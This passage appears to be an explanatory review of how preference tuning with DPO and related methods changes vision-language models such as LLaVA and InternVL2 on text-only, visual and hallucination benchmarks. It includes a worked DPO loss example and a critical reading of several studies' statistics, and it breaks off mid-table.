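# Side effects of preference tuning on the capabilities of vision-language models

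## How vision-language models are built and preference-tuned

A vision-language model combines a language model with an image encoder so that it can respond in text to images and text. Developers train it in several stages, and one of the last is often preference tuning. They take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and adjust the model's weights to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The aim is usually to reduce hallucination, meaning statements about an image that the image does not support, such as describing a vase on an empty table. Because the same weights produce all of the model's output, tuning can also change how well the model follows written instructions, how much of an image it describes, or how often it picks the right option in a multiple-choice test. Researchers call the resulting loss of capability an alignment tax, but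 side effects can also be improvements.

### Joining an image encoder to a language model

Much of the controlled work on these side effects dates from 2024 and uses LLaVA, an openly released family of models from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft Research. One of LLaVA's three parts is the image encoder, a CLIP network that was trained to match images with their captions before it was attached to a language model. The encoder divides an image into a grid and turns each cell into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In LLaVA-1.5, the October 2023 version, the grid is 24 by 24, so one image becomes 576 vectors (*Imp*, 2024).

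The connector then converts these vectors to the size of the language model's word embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens (words or pieces of words) inside the model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original LLaVA, in which the connector is a single matrix that multiplies each image vector. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network. The third part is the language model, Vicuna, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA. It receives the image vectors and the question's tokens as one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time.

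Training runs in two stages. The first stage updates only the connector and keeps the encoder and the language model frozen. Liu and colleagues trained the connector on 595,000 captioned images, after which it could translate image features into vectors that the language model could already process. The second stage, visual instruction tuning, is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on image questions with model answers. It updates both the connector and the language model while the encoder stays frozen. The training raises the probability of each token in the given answer, and question tokens do not count towards the loss.

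Liu and colleagues generated the original 158,000 examples with text-only GPT-4. They gave it the captions of each image and the coordinates of the objects in it, and GPT-4 wrote conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions as if it could see the image. For LLaVA-1.5, the team widened the mix to 665,000 examples, which *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists by source. Only 40,000, or 6%, are text-only conversations. About 310,000, nearly half, come from question sets where the model is told to answer with a single word, a short phrase or the letter of an option.

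That composition suggests why visual instruction tuning can weaken text-only ability, the model's performance on prompts without an informative image. The language model has already been trained on essays, code, advice and long explanations, but in the second stage it is trained mostly on questions such as what colour a shirt is. The updates that fit it to these narrower tasks overwrite weights that the older skills depended on. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes the loss as a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases the results of earlier training. The amount of forgetting seems to depend on the starting model. *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (2024) links milder forgetting to language models that had already been instruction-tuned on text, and suggests that the similarity between the two kinds of instruction data protects them.

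Narrow data may not be the whole explanation. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, trace the damage to the attention sink, an early position in the text that receives a large part of a language model's attention whatever the content. On their account, visual training disturbs the sink, and the tasks that suffer most are those with exact output rules, where a small slip fails the whole answer. Their main comparison covers six pairs of models, so it is suggestive at best about models in general. It does show that the problem persists in models newer than LLaVA, since the pairs include systems such as Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, whose developers also updated the language model's weights. The cause of the damage affects what preference tuning could repair. If the cause was narrow data, further training on fuller and more varied answers might restore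 some of the lost ability. It is less obvious that such training would repair a disturbed attention pattern.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of one prompt, a chosen (better) answer and a rejected (worse) one. For a vision-language model, the prompt contains an image and text. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of making pairs. In ranking, people or a strong model compare several finished answers. In construction, someone edits one answer to produce the other, by correcting its mistakes or inserting new ones.

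Developers could train a separate reward model on such pairs and then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective with an ordinary loss function, and Amirloo and colleagues describe it as the most widely used one for aligning vision-language models. Its inventors, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the reinforcement-learning goal: maximise a reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x, minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a reference model. The reference model, written π_ref, is the frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning. This problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Turned around, the solution expresses the reward through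 the two models' probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here Z(x) is the rescaling factor, which would be very expensive to compute because it sums over all possible answers. It depends only on the prompt, though. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that a judge picks one answer over another depends only on the difference of their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model:

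$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta_w - \Delta_l\right]\right)$$

Each Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability from the reference model to the model in training. For the chosen answer y_w, Δ_w = log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x), where π_θ is the model in training, with weights θ. Δ_l is the same difference for the rejected answer y_l. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. Training averages the loss over all pairs. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum over tokens, and the loss depends on the length of both answers.

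In this example, a photograph shows a cat next to a cup. The chosen answer is "A cat sits beside a cup" and the rejected answer is "A cat sits beside a vase". The log-probabilities below are invented for illustration, and the reference model initially gives the vase answer the higher probability.

| | Chosen (cup) | Rejected (vase) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability, reference model | −14.0 | −12.0 |
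| Log-probability, model in training | −13.0 | −16.0 |
| Change from the reference model | +1.0 | −4.0 |

The bracket in the loss is the difference between the two changes, 1.0 − (−4.0) = 5.0. Multiplying by β = 0.1 gives 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. Before the first training step the two models are identical, so both changes are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Training has therefore lowered the loss by about 0.22. The loss would have fallen by the same amount if the log-probability of the chosen answer had dropped to −16.0 and that of the rejected one to −19.0, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. Such a fall in the chosen answer's probability is called likelihood displacement.

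β sets how strongly the training restrains departures from the reference model. With β = 0.5 the same gap of 5.0 becomes 2.5, and the loss is already down to 0.079. With β = 0.1 the gap has to reach 25 before the loss is that low. This matters because the gradient of the loss, the direction in which training moves the weights, carries a factor that shrinks as the scaled gap grows: it is 0.5 at the start and 0.076 once the scaled gap is 2.5. A small β thus keeps the pressure on for longer and lets the model travel further. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, put the trade-off in terms of capabilities: a larger β helps to preserve generalisation, while a smaller one puts more weight on the preferences and risks overfitting. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Qiu and colleagues set 0.2 for vision-language models.

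The restraint has two limits. When preference tuning follows visual instruction tuning, the reference model is the visually tuned model, so β keeps the new model close to one that may already have lost some of its text ability. The loss also compares the two models only on the answers in the preference pairs. If every pair concerns a photograph, the loss does not directly measure changes in how the model writes an email or a proof.

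### Four families of tests

Text-only tests measure how well a vision-language model retains the skills of its original language model. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn conversations on subjects from writing to mathematics, and a strong language model grades each answer from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions and reports how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to that of a fixed baseline. MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, scored by accuracy. IFEval has 541 prompts with rules that a program can verify, such as a minimum length, an exact phrase or a single permitted language. Choi and colleagues use IFEval as their main measure because it scores only whether an answer follows the rules, regardless of the quality of its content. A model's IFEval score can therefore drop even if it keeps its knowledge and its MMLU score.

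Open-ended visual benchmarks collect free-form answers about images. The harder version of LLaVA-Bench, "In-the-Wild", has 24 images and 60 questions. GPT-4 grades the answers without access to the images. For each question, it receives a detailed human-written description of the image, the tested model's answer, and a reference answer that GPT-4 itself wrote from that description. It then scores both answers from 1 to 10, and the reported score is the tested model's total as a percentage of the reference total. Liu and colleagues instructed the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, so a sparse answer can lose marks even if it is entirely true. MM-Vet also uses GPT-4, which compares each answer with a reference answer and scores it from 0 to 1.

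Short-answer visual benchmarks are scored without a judge, by matching a word, a yes or no, or an option letter. GQA consists of questions about the content and layout of a scene, which the model must answer with a word or phrase. The perception part of MME, which most papers report, consists of yes-or-no questions. Its score is the sum of points over subtests, with a maximum of 2,000, which is why MME results run into four digits. SEED-Bench and MMBench are multiple-choice. MMBench repeats each question with the options in a different order and gives credit only if the model is right every time. Liu and colleagues evaluated LLaVA-1.5 with an added line in the prompt requesting the short format. A model that drifts towards full sentences can be marked wrong for a correct answer, for example if it responds "The man is wearing a yellow shirt" when the expected string is "yellow".

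Hallucination tests vary the most in design. In POPE, the model answers yes or no to whether a named object is in the picture. The absent objects are chosen at random, because they are common in general, or because they often appear alongside objects that are in the picture. Results are usually reported as F1, which combines the share of the model's yes answers that are correct with the share of present objects it confirms. Because POPE only requires short answers, a model can do well on it and still invent things in a long description. MMHal-Bench uses open questions instead, and GPT-4 marks the answers from 0 to 6, penalising invented content.

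Object HalBench and AMBER examine whole descriptions by counting objects. The method goes back to a metric called CHAIR: software extracts the objects that a description mentions and compares them with a list of what is in the image. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, annotated 1,004 images for the purpose and gave every model the same prompt, "Describe this image." Let M be the set of objects that a response mentions, after the removal of nouns such as "picture" that are on no annotation list, and let A be the set of objects annotated in the image. Three measures follow:

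- The hallucinated-object share (CHAIR) is 1 − |M ∩ A| / |M|, the fraction of mentioned objects that are not in the image.
- Coverage (Cover) is |M ∩ A| / |A|, the fraction of annotated objects that the response mentions.
- The share of responses with any hallucination (Hal) counts a response as 1 if it mentions at least one absent object and as 0 otherwise, and takes the average.

Suppose an image has ten annotated objects. A response that mentions six objects, five of them real, has a hallucinated-object share of 16.7% and a coverage of 50%, and it counts as hallucinating. A shorter response that mentions only three real objects scores zero on both error measures and has a coverage of 30%. Judged by errors alone, the second response is better, even though it omits most of the objects. Wang and colleagues define the ideal as few errors without a significant loss of coverage, and *Does Playing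 it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) accordingly pairs each error score with a measure of how informative the same response is. The three measures in this example cover only objects, so getting the colour of a cup wrong doesn't affect them. AMBER tests attributes and relations separately, with yes-or-no questions.

Scores from AMBER and Object HalBench are not interchangeable, even when they have the same name. According to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), AMBER calculates the percentage of invented objects in each response and averages the percentages, while Object HalBench calculates a single percentage from the objects in all responses combined. If one response has one invented object out of two and another has one out of ten, AMBER's method gives 30% and Object HalBench's gives 16.7%.

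A developer who tunes a model to mention fewer objects that are not in the image normally reports results from the last family of tests. The remaining question is which scores in the other three families also change, in which direction, and why.

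## The experiment in which DPO restored text-only scores

*Multi-modal preference alignment remedies regression of visual instruction tuning on language model* (Li, Lin and Pei, 2024) reports that preference tuning on image questions improved a vision-language model's answers to prompts without images. The model was LLaVA-1.5-13B, which is built on the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. On the text-only benchmark MT-Bench, Vicuna scores 6.57 out of 10 and LLaVA 5.99, so visual instruction tuning had lowered the score by 0.58 points. After DPO on about 5,000 preference pairs, all about images, LLaVA scored 6.73.

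Developers already countered the loss of text-only ability by mixing text conversations into the visual training data, but this either had a weak effect or required much more data and a larger model. LLaVA-1.5's mix included 40,000 text conversations that Vicuna had already trained on, and the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA still scored below the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna's 6.17. mPLUG-Owl2, another vision-language model, used 548,000 text examples in a total of 1.2 million and partly separate weights for image and text tokens, which increased its size from 7.2 to 8.2 billion parameters. A repair that works with only 5,000 image pairs would need far less data.

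### From 6,000 image prompts to 5,084 pairs

The team took 3,000 prompts from each of two existing datasets. SciGraphQA has questions about graphs in scientific papers. LRV-Instruct has questions about objects in images, and some of those objects are absent, so a model has to notice the false premise. LLaVA-1.5-13B wrote four answers to each prompt, at a sampling temperature that made them differ. Both answers in every preference pair therefore came from the model that the team was about to tune.

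Google's Gemini Pro then received the image, the question and the four answers. It rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and explained its scores. The rating guide came from HelpSteer, a text dataset that people had labelled. Li and colleagues chose Gemini partly because GPT-4 is the judge in several of the benchmarks, and a model trained on GPT-4's ratings might just learn to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

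Using a different labeller reduces that risk, but two language models can still prefer similar answers. In one example from the appendix, two answers describe the same room, but one mentions sculptures on a long table and the other mentions wooden shoes. Gemini scored the sculpture answer higher and gave its greater detail as the reason, while human annotators in an earlier project had preferred the answer with the shoes.

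To turn ratings into pairs, the team made the best-rated answer the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in summed ratings. As written, this filter is backwards, because it requires the preferred answer to score at least two points lower than the rejected one. This is almost certainly a slip, since the same sentence describes the preferred answer as the best one, but it remains in a revised version of the paper. It is also unclear which ratings were summed. In one sentence the sum covers helpfulness and correctness, and in another it also includes coherence.

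After filtering, 5,084 pairs remained, 2,562 from LRV-Instruct and 2,522 from SciGraphQA. The preprint's abstract gives the dataset size as 6,000 entries, which is the number of prompts. The version published at the ACL conference in August 2024, *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models*, gives 5,000 in its abstract, with the same headline scores. The team released the pairs, so other researchers do not have to reconstruct them from the faulty description. In *Visual Question and Answering Preference Alignment with ORPO and DPO*, Grover and de Bruijn used the pairs to tune BLIP, an older visual question-answering model, but did not test its text-only ability.

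### DPO against supervised training on the same prompts

For DPO, the team set β to 0.1 and trained with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small set of additional ones. With the team's batch settings, each update covered 128 pairs, so one pass through the data took only about 40 updates. Three other methods used the same prompts:

- In standard SFT, LLaVA learned to reproduce answers that Gemini itself had written.
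- In rejection sampling, LLaVA learned to reproduce the best-rated of its own four answers.
- In SteerLM, LLaVA learned from its own answers with a description of their rated quality in the prompt, so that a user can later ask for high quality.

Li and colleagues also compared these models with LLaVA-RLHF, a model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023, *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*). The AlpacaEval scores in the table come from using GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

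| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | POPE | MMBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B | 6.57 | 81.4 | – | – | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5.99 | 79.3 | 36.3 | 73.1 | 0.859 | 67.4 |
| After SFT on Gemini's answers | 5.01 | 50.2 | 36.5 | 63.7 | 0.850 | 65.4 |
| After SteerLM | 5.70 | 68.8 | 35.2 | 67.0 | 0.878 | 65.1 |
| After rejection sampling | 6.22 | 74.9 | 38.0 | 70.6 | 0.883 | 67.6 |
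| After DPO | 6.73 | 86.4 | 41.2 | 79.1 | 0.870 | 66.8 |
| LLaVA-RLHF-13B | 6.18 | 81.0 | 37.2 | 76.8 | 0.869 | 60.1 |

Of the four methods, only DPO raised both text scores. SFT on Gemini's answers lowered them most, by about one point on MT-Bench and 29 points on AlpacaEval. Further training on these image prompts is therefore not enough to restore text-only ability, and it can make the forgetting much worse even when a stronger model writes the answers.

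The comparison with rejection sampling is more informative, because its training answers were largely the ones that DPO used as chosen answers. Rejection sampling gained 0.23 points on MT-Bench but lost 4.4 on AlpacaEval, so it is unclear whether it helped. DPO, which also uses the rejected answers, gained 0.74 points on MT-Bench and 7.1 on AlpacaEval. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the contrast between better and worse answers. However, the comparison is confounded by learning rate, which was 4 × 10⁻⁴ for the three supervised methods, eight times that of DPO. Learning rates for different loss functions are not directly comparable, but a lower rate might have preserved some of the text-only ability that the supervised models lost.

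DPO again did best on the open-ended visual benchmarks, raising MM-Vet by 4.9 points and LLaVA-Bench by 6.0, while all three supervised methods lowered LLaVA-Bench. On the short-answer benchmarks, DPO lowered MMBench from 67.4 to 66.8, and rejection sampling scored slightly higher than DPO on both MMBench and POPE. Li and colleagues report roughly 4,700 questions for MMBench, so the 0.6-point drop is about 28 questions, too few to distinguish from chance. Their phrase "minimal alignment tax" fits this benchmark, although other studies have found larger accuracy losses after DPO.

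Li and colleagues also link the text gains to the open-ended visual gains, citing a correlation of 0.73 between MT-Bench and MM-Vet scores, with n = 7 and p = 0.1. A p-value of 0.1 is weak support. The table contains seven models, but Vicuna cannot process images and has no MM-Vet score. Calculating the correlation from the other six gives the same coefficient and p-value, so the reported result probably uses six models rather than seven. The correlation also depends heavily on the DPO model, dropping to 0.47 among the other five when it is excluded.

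### More pairs, swapped labels and irrelevant images

Li and colleagues repeated the DPO training with smaller portions of the data. MT-Bench scores rose from 5.99 with no pairs to 6.73 with all 5,084. They report that the model overtook Vicuna with less than 75% of the data, or 4,200 pairs. (These two numbers do not match, since 75% of 5,084 is 3,813.) The highest score came with the full dataset, so it is unclear where the benefit would level off.

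In the revised version of the paper, the team tested whether Gemini's ratings carried a real signal. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs and trained again:

| Share of pairs swapped | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6.73 |
| 25% | 6.35 |
| 50% | 6.26 |
| 75% | 5.99 |

The steady decline supports the team's conclusion that the ratings are consistent. It also supports reading the backwards filter as a slip, because if the team had trained on reversed pairs, swapping them should have helped. The results with 50% and 75% of the pairs swapped are harder to explain. At 50%, the preferences cancel out on average, yet the model still scored 0.27 points above the untuned LLaVA, more than a third of the full gain. At 75%, training favoured the worse answers on balance, yet the model ended at its starting score rather than below it. Either part of the gain has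 nothing to do with which answer Gemini preferred, or MT-Bench scores vary by a few tenths from one training run to the next. The two explanations can't be distinguished from the published results, which include only one score for each condition.

The researchers also ran MT-Bench with a random photograph attached to the prompts, since a user may ask a text question while an unrelated picture is still in the conversation. The DPO model scored 6.63, LLaVA 5.92, and InstructBLIP, a vision-language model built on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, 4.73. Li and colleagues call their model more robust than the others in this setting. It had the highest score of the vision-language models, but the photograph lowered its score by 0.10 points and LLaVA's by 0.07. The gain from DPO therefore persists when an irrelevant image is present, but the test doesn't show that DPO made the model less sensitive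 to such images.

In the revised version, the team also used the preference pairs from the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA to tune the 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's MT-Bench score rose from 5.87 to 6.23, just above the 6.17 of the matching Vicuna, and its MM-Vet score rose from 30.5 to 39.8. The main result is therefore not limited to one set of weights, though both models belong to the same family and learned from the same pairs.

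### Why LLaVA-RLHF is a poor yardstick

Li and colleagues describe LLaVA-RLHF's MMBench score of 60.1 as a drop from LLaVA-1.5's 67.4, but LLaVA-RLHF did not start from LLaVA-1.5. Much of their case for DPO's low alignment tax rests on the contrast between this 7.3-point drop and DPO's 0.6-point drop. Sun and colleagues first trained a separate model, LLaVA-SFT+, on about 220,000 examples, a third of the size of LLaVA-1.5's mix, and used the original LLaVA's single-matrix connector. Reinforcement learning then raised the 13-billion-parameter model's MMBench score from 57.5 to 60.1, so the 7.3-point gap reflects the different starting models rather than an alignment tax. The 7-billion-parameter model's score did fall slightly, from 52.1 to 51.4.

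The text scores have the same problem. LLaVA-RLHF's 6.18 on MT-Bench and 81.0 on AlpacaEval are somewhat higher than LLaVA-1.5's scores, but the table has no text scores for LLaVA-SFT+, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning contributed.

Li and colleagues also present DPO as far more data-efficient than LLaVA-RLHF, with 5,000 examples against 82,000. The larger figure matches the sum of Sun and colleagues' 10,000 human comparisons for the reward model and 72,000 prompts for which the model generated its own answers during reinforcement learning. Counting only comparisons, LLaVA-RLHF used about twice as many as DPO. DPO was still simpler, since it needed no reward model.

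Li and colleagues also had Gemini rate 500 answer pairs from Sun and colleagues' human preference data, and the correlations between its ratings and the human choices were below 0.1. They attribute this to subjectivity in the human labels, but part of the disagreement may come from the instructions. Sun and colleagues had asked their annotators to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only in a tie, whereas Gemini rated helpfulness and correctness separately. Either way, it remains unclear whether people would prefer the same answers as Gemini.

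### Single runs, a favourable search and one judge

Li and colleagues ran each benchmark once per model and give no error bars. On MT-Bench, each model's score is the average of 160 grades, one per turn. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is only a rough assumption, each average has a standard error of about 0.16, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.22. The DPO model's lead of 0.74 over the untuned LLaVA is more than three times as large as this second figure, but its lead over Vicuna is only 0.16. The claim that DPO restored the lost points is therefore much better supported than the claim that it surpassed the original language model.

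The AlpacaEval result is less clear, partly because the paper lists 160 evaluations instead of the full 805. The rise from 79.3 to 86.4 would be 1.7 standard errors on 160 instructions and 3.8 on all 805. The initial loss is doubtful in either case, because the 2.1 points between Vicuna and LLaVA are at most about one standard error. DPO may have had little to restore on this test and may have improved the answers in some other way.

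The choice of training settings also favoured DPO, because the team compared settings by their scores on LLaVA-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the final table. They tried eight combinations on a sample of 1,000 pairs, varying β, the learning rate and whether the loss used an answer's total log-probability or the average per token. The scores ranged from 59.1 to 77.4, against 73.1 for the untuned model, so DPO did not reliably help even with the same pairs. The best combination used a β of 0.1, the higher learning rate and total log-probabilities. Using per-token averages instead, with the other settings unchanged, lowered the score to 60.4. All four combinations with the lower learning rate scored between 73.1 and 74.4.

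This search probably inflated the final LLaVA-Bench score of 79.1 somewhat, and the paper reports no comparable search for the supervised methods. The team did not use MT-Bench or AlpacaEval to choose settings, so those results are more reliable. The search may still have affected them, because GPT-4 judges open-ended answers in all three benchmarks, and settings that earn higher scores from it on one may do so on the others.

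Li and colleagues explain their result with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge in its initial large-scale training and that later tuning mainly teaches it a format for its answers. On this view, visual instruction tuning had changed LLaVA's way of answering more than its knowledge, and a few thousand examples were enough to reverse the change. The experiment cannot confirm this because both text benchmarks use GPT-4 to score free-form answers, and those scores may reflect length or style as well as skill. The team did not run MMLU or IFEval, which are scored without a judge.

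## What the text-only gains consist of

LLaVA's gains on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval could reflect a better answering style rather than better knowledge or reasoning. Tests with fixed answers distinguish the two more clearly. If preference tuning on images restored knowledge and reasoning, accuracy on exam questions, arithmetic and code should rise too. The available results show narrow gains. One model improved mainly on two of thirteen tests and lost accuracy on MMLU.

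### Thirteen text-only tests on InternVL2

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tuned InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, on about three million preference pairs, each of which included an image. Their loss, mixed preference optimisation (MPO), combines DPO with other terms, including SFT on the chosen answers. As a control, they trained the same starting model on those answers with SFT alone.

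| Test | Content | Before | After SFT | After MPO | Change with MPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Exam questions, 57 subjects | 73.2 | 71.8 | 71.0 | −2.2 |
| Gaokao | Chinese university entrance exam | 75.0 | 74.4 | 74.8 | −0.2 |
| TriviaQA | Factual recall | 62.0 | 63.7 | 64.2 | +2.2 |
| Natural Questions | Factual recall | 28.1 | 28.2 | 29.3 | +1.2 |
| C3 | Chinese reading comprehension | 94.2 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 0.0 |
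| RACE-high | English reading comprehension | 90.8 | 90.6 | 90.6 | −0.2 |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 72.7 | 72.1 | 71.8 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.0 | −0.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 39.5 | 40.1 | 40.4 | +0.9 |
| TheoremQA | Complex science problems | 15.6 | 15.8 | 20.8 | +5.2 |
| IFEval | Checkable instructions | 52.3 | 53.6 | 56.4 | +4.1 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 69.5 | 68.3 | 68.9 | −0.6 |
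| MBPP | Programming | 58.8 | 58.0 | 61.5 | +2.7 |
| Average | | 62.1 | 62.0 | 63.0 | +0.9 |

The changes on the 13 tests add up to 11.6 points, an average gain of 0.9. TheoremQA and IFEval contribute 9.3 of those points, or 80%. On the other 11 tests, the average change is only 0.2 points: four scores rise, six fall and one stays the same.

The loss on MMLU is better supported than either of the two large gains. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a fall of 2.2 points is roughly 300 questions, or four standard errors. TheoremQA has 800 questions, and its rise is about 2.7 standard errors. IFEval's rise is about 22 of its 541 prompts, or about 1.4 standard errors. These rough estimates treat the two models' results as independent samples and ignore variation between training runs. SFT on the chosen answers also lowered the MMLU score, by 1.4 points, which suggests that the training data caused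 much of the loss.

Scores on other knowledge tests moved the opposite way. TriviaQA rose by 2.2 points, but SFT alone gave 1.7 of them, so most of that gain did not require rejected answers. The reasoning results are also uneven: TheoremQA rose, but GSM8K fell slightly and MATH rose by less than a point. A general improvement in reasoning should have raised GSM8K and MATH as well.

The format of the training answers may be one reason for the jump on TheoremQA. For questions with a known solution, the model had to reason step by step and finish with a line beginning "Final answer". Wang and colleagues treated responses without a clear final answer as rejected. A program that marks TheoremQA has to find the result in the model's response, so a model could gain points by stating its result more clearly. But the SFT control learned from answers in the same format and gained only 0.2 points.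 Imitating the format was evidently not enough to produce the jump, though penalising answers that broke it may have been.

The table shows an improvement over the visually tuned model. It has no row for the language model inside InternVL2-8B, so the size of any earlier loss is unknown, and the table cannot show whether the improvement is a recovery.

### What LLaVA had lost before preference tuning

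Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024) provide the missing comparison for LLaVA in *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*. They ran eight text tests on several LLaVA models and on the language models they are built on, Vicuna and Mistral. The last column below shows results for a repair method that needs no training, described at the end of this section.

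| Test | Vicuna-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Mistral-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 56.5 | 56.3 | 66.0 | 59.7 | 64.2 |
| MMLU | 48.6 | 49.4 | 59.0 | 57.8 | 59.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 59.9 | 68.3 | 66.8 | 72.2 | 74.0 |
| WinoGrande | 70.0 | 70.5 | 73.7 | 71.2 | 72.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.5 | 76.2 | 81.3 | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| RACE-high | 41.6 | 42.8 | 46.1 | 44.6 | 44.1 |
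| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 36.0 | 35.6 | 31.4 | 34.2 |
| GSM8K | 20.1 | 16.7 | 39.5 | 32.8 | 43.1 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B matched or beat Vicuna on six of seven multiple-choice tests and trailed by only 0.2 points on the other, HellaSwag. It clearly lost only on GSM8K, the one test here that requires a written solution. In Li and colleagues' results, the same LLaVA model also scored below Vicuna on MT-Bench until DPO closed the gap. Since the model still had its exam knowledge before DPO, the MT-Bench loss and recovery more likely came from changes in how it writes out answers, perhaps including multi-step working.

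That conclusion does not hold for every LLaVA model. The version built on Mistral lost accuracy on seven of the eight tests, including 6.3 points on HellaSwag and 6.7 on GSM8K. Ratzlaff and colleagues suggest that stronger language models have more to lose, though they tested only two.

In one study, CommonsenseQA scores rose after visual instruction tuning in every LLaVA model tested, before any preference tuning. The researchers examined 60 questions that a LLaVA model answered correctly and its language model did not, such as where cars usually travel very fast. They judged that a picture could convey the relevant knowledge for 60% of them. Some text-only gains may therefore come from facts learned from images rather than from preferences. The effect on broad averages seems small. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compares models pre-trained with and without the image content and finds nearly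 equal averages over 15 text tests, with somewhat higher scores for commonsense, coding and general understanding when the images were present.

### Length, own samples, instruction-following and small changes

Language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, even when the extra text adds nothing. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested this by padding lists with reworded repetitions, and found that the padding misled GPT-4 much less often than weaker judges. To correct for this bias, AlpacaEval added a length-controlled win rate in 2024, which estimates how often the judge would prefer a model if both answers were equally long. Li and colleagues' AlpacaEval scores are win rates without this correction.

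Answer length could therefore explain part of LLaVA's gain. The many short-answer questions in its visual training data may have made its answers shorter, and DPO on fuller answers might have reversed this, especially if Gemini's ratings favoured detail. In the settings search, DPO helped when it used total log-probabilities, which depend on answer length, and did harm when it used per-token averages. This fits the length explanation, but averaging also makes the log-probability differences much smaller, which has the same effect as lowering β and could account for the result instead.

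Rejection sampling used largely the same preferred answers as DPO and still lowered the AlpacaEval score, which is evidence against a simple version of the length explanation. If training on longer answers were enough to raise the score, rejection sampling should have raised it too. However, DPO can make a model's answers longer than the preferred ones, because its loss rewards any change that separates preferred answers from rejected ones. Comparing answer lengths before and after tuning would help test whether length explains the gains.

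Judge bias cannot explain the InternVL2 results, because those 13 tests have reference answers, executable checks or explicit rules. The training pairs also did not consistently favour longer answers. Chosen answers were shorter on average than rejected ones in the 2.5 million pairs with a known solution (300 tokens versus 351), but longer in the remaining 750,000 pairs (211 versus 171).

Another explanation is that the models learned from their own answers. LLaVA wrote both answers in each of its pairs, and Wang and colleagues sampled theirs from the InternVL2 family. Training on such answers should overwrite less, because they already resemble what the model would write. In SFT, LLaVA did lose far more on AlpacaEval by imitating Gemini's answers than by imitating its own. But self-generated answers do not explain the gains, because SFT on them left InternVL2's average almost unchanged.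 They are not necessary for gains, since the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA improved on MT-Bench with pairs from the 13-billion-parameter model.

Better instruction-following has more direct support. Wang and colleagues attribute the IFEval gain to using answers that ignored the instructions as rejected examples. SFT, which trains only on compliant answers, raised IFEval by 1.3 points. MPO, which also lowers the probability of non-compliant answers, raised it by 4.1. Learning to follow the format requested in image questions could carry over to text prompts, because the instruction is text in both cases. Choi and colleagues found that visual training most damages a model's ability to follow exact output rules, so restoring that ability would also be most useful. The main weakness is statistical, because MPO's gain over SFT amounts to only about 15 prompts.

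Preference tuning may also disturb the language model less than SFT does. Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, built small vision-language models from Qwen2.5 language models and SigLIP2 image encoders. They then trained copies of each with SFT or DPO on the same 20,000 examples from Wang and colleagues' preference data:

| Language model size | Training | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
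| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | SFT | 30.7 | 45.8 | 33.4 |
| 0.5 billion | DPO | 38.1 | 45.3 | 34.7 |
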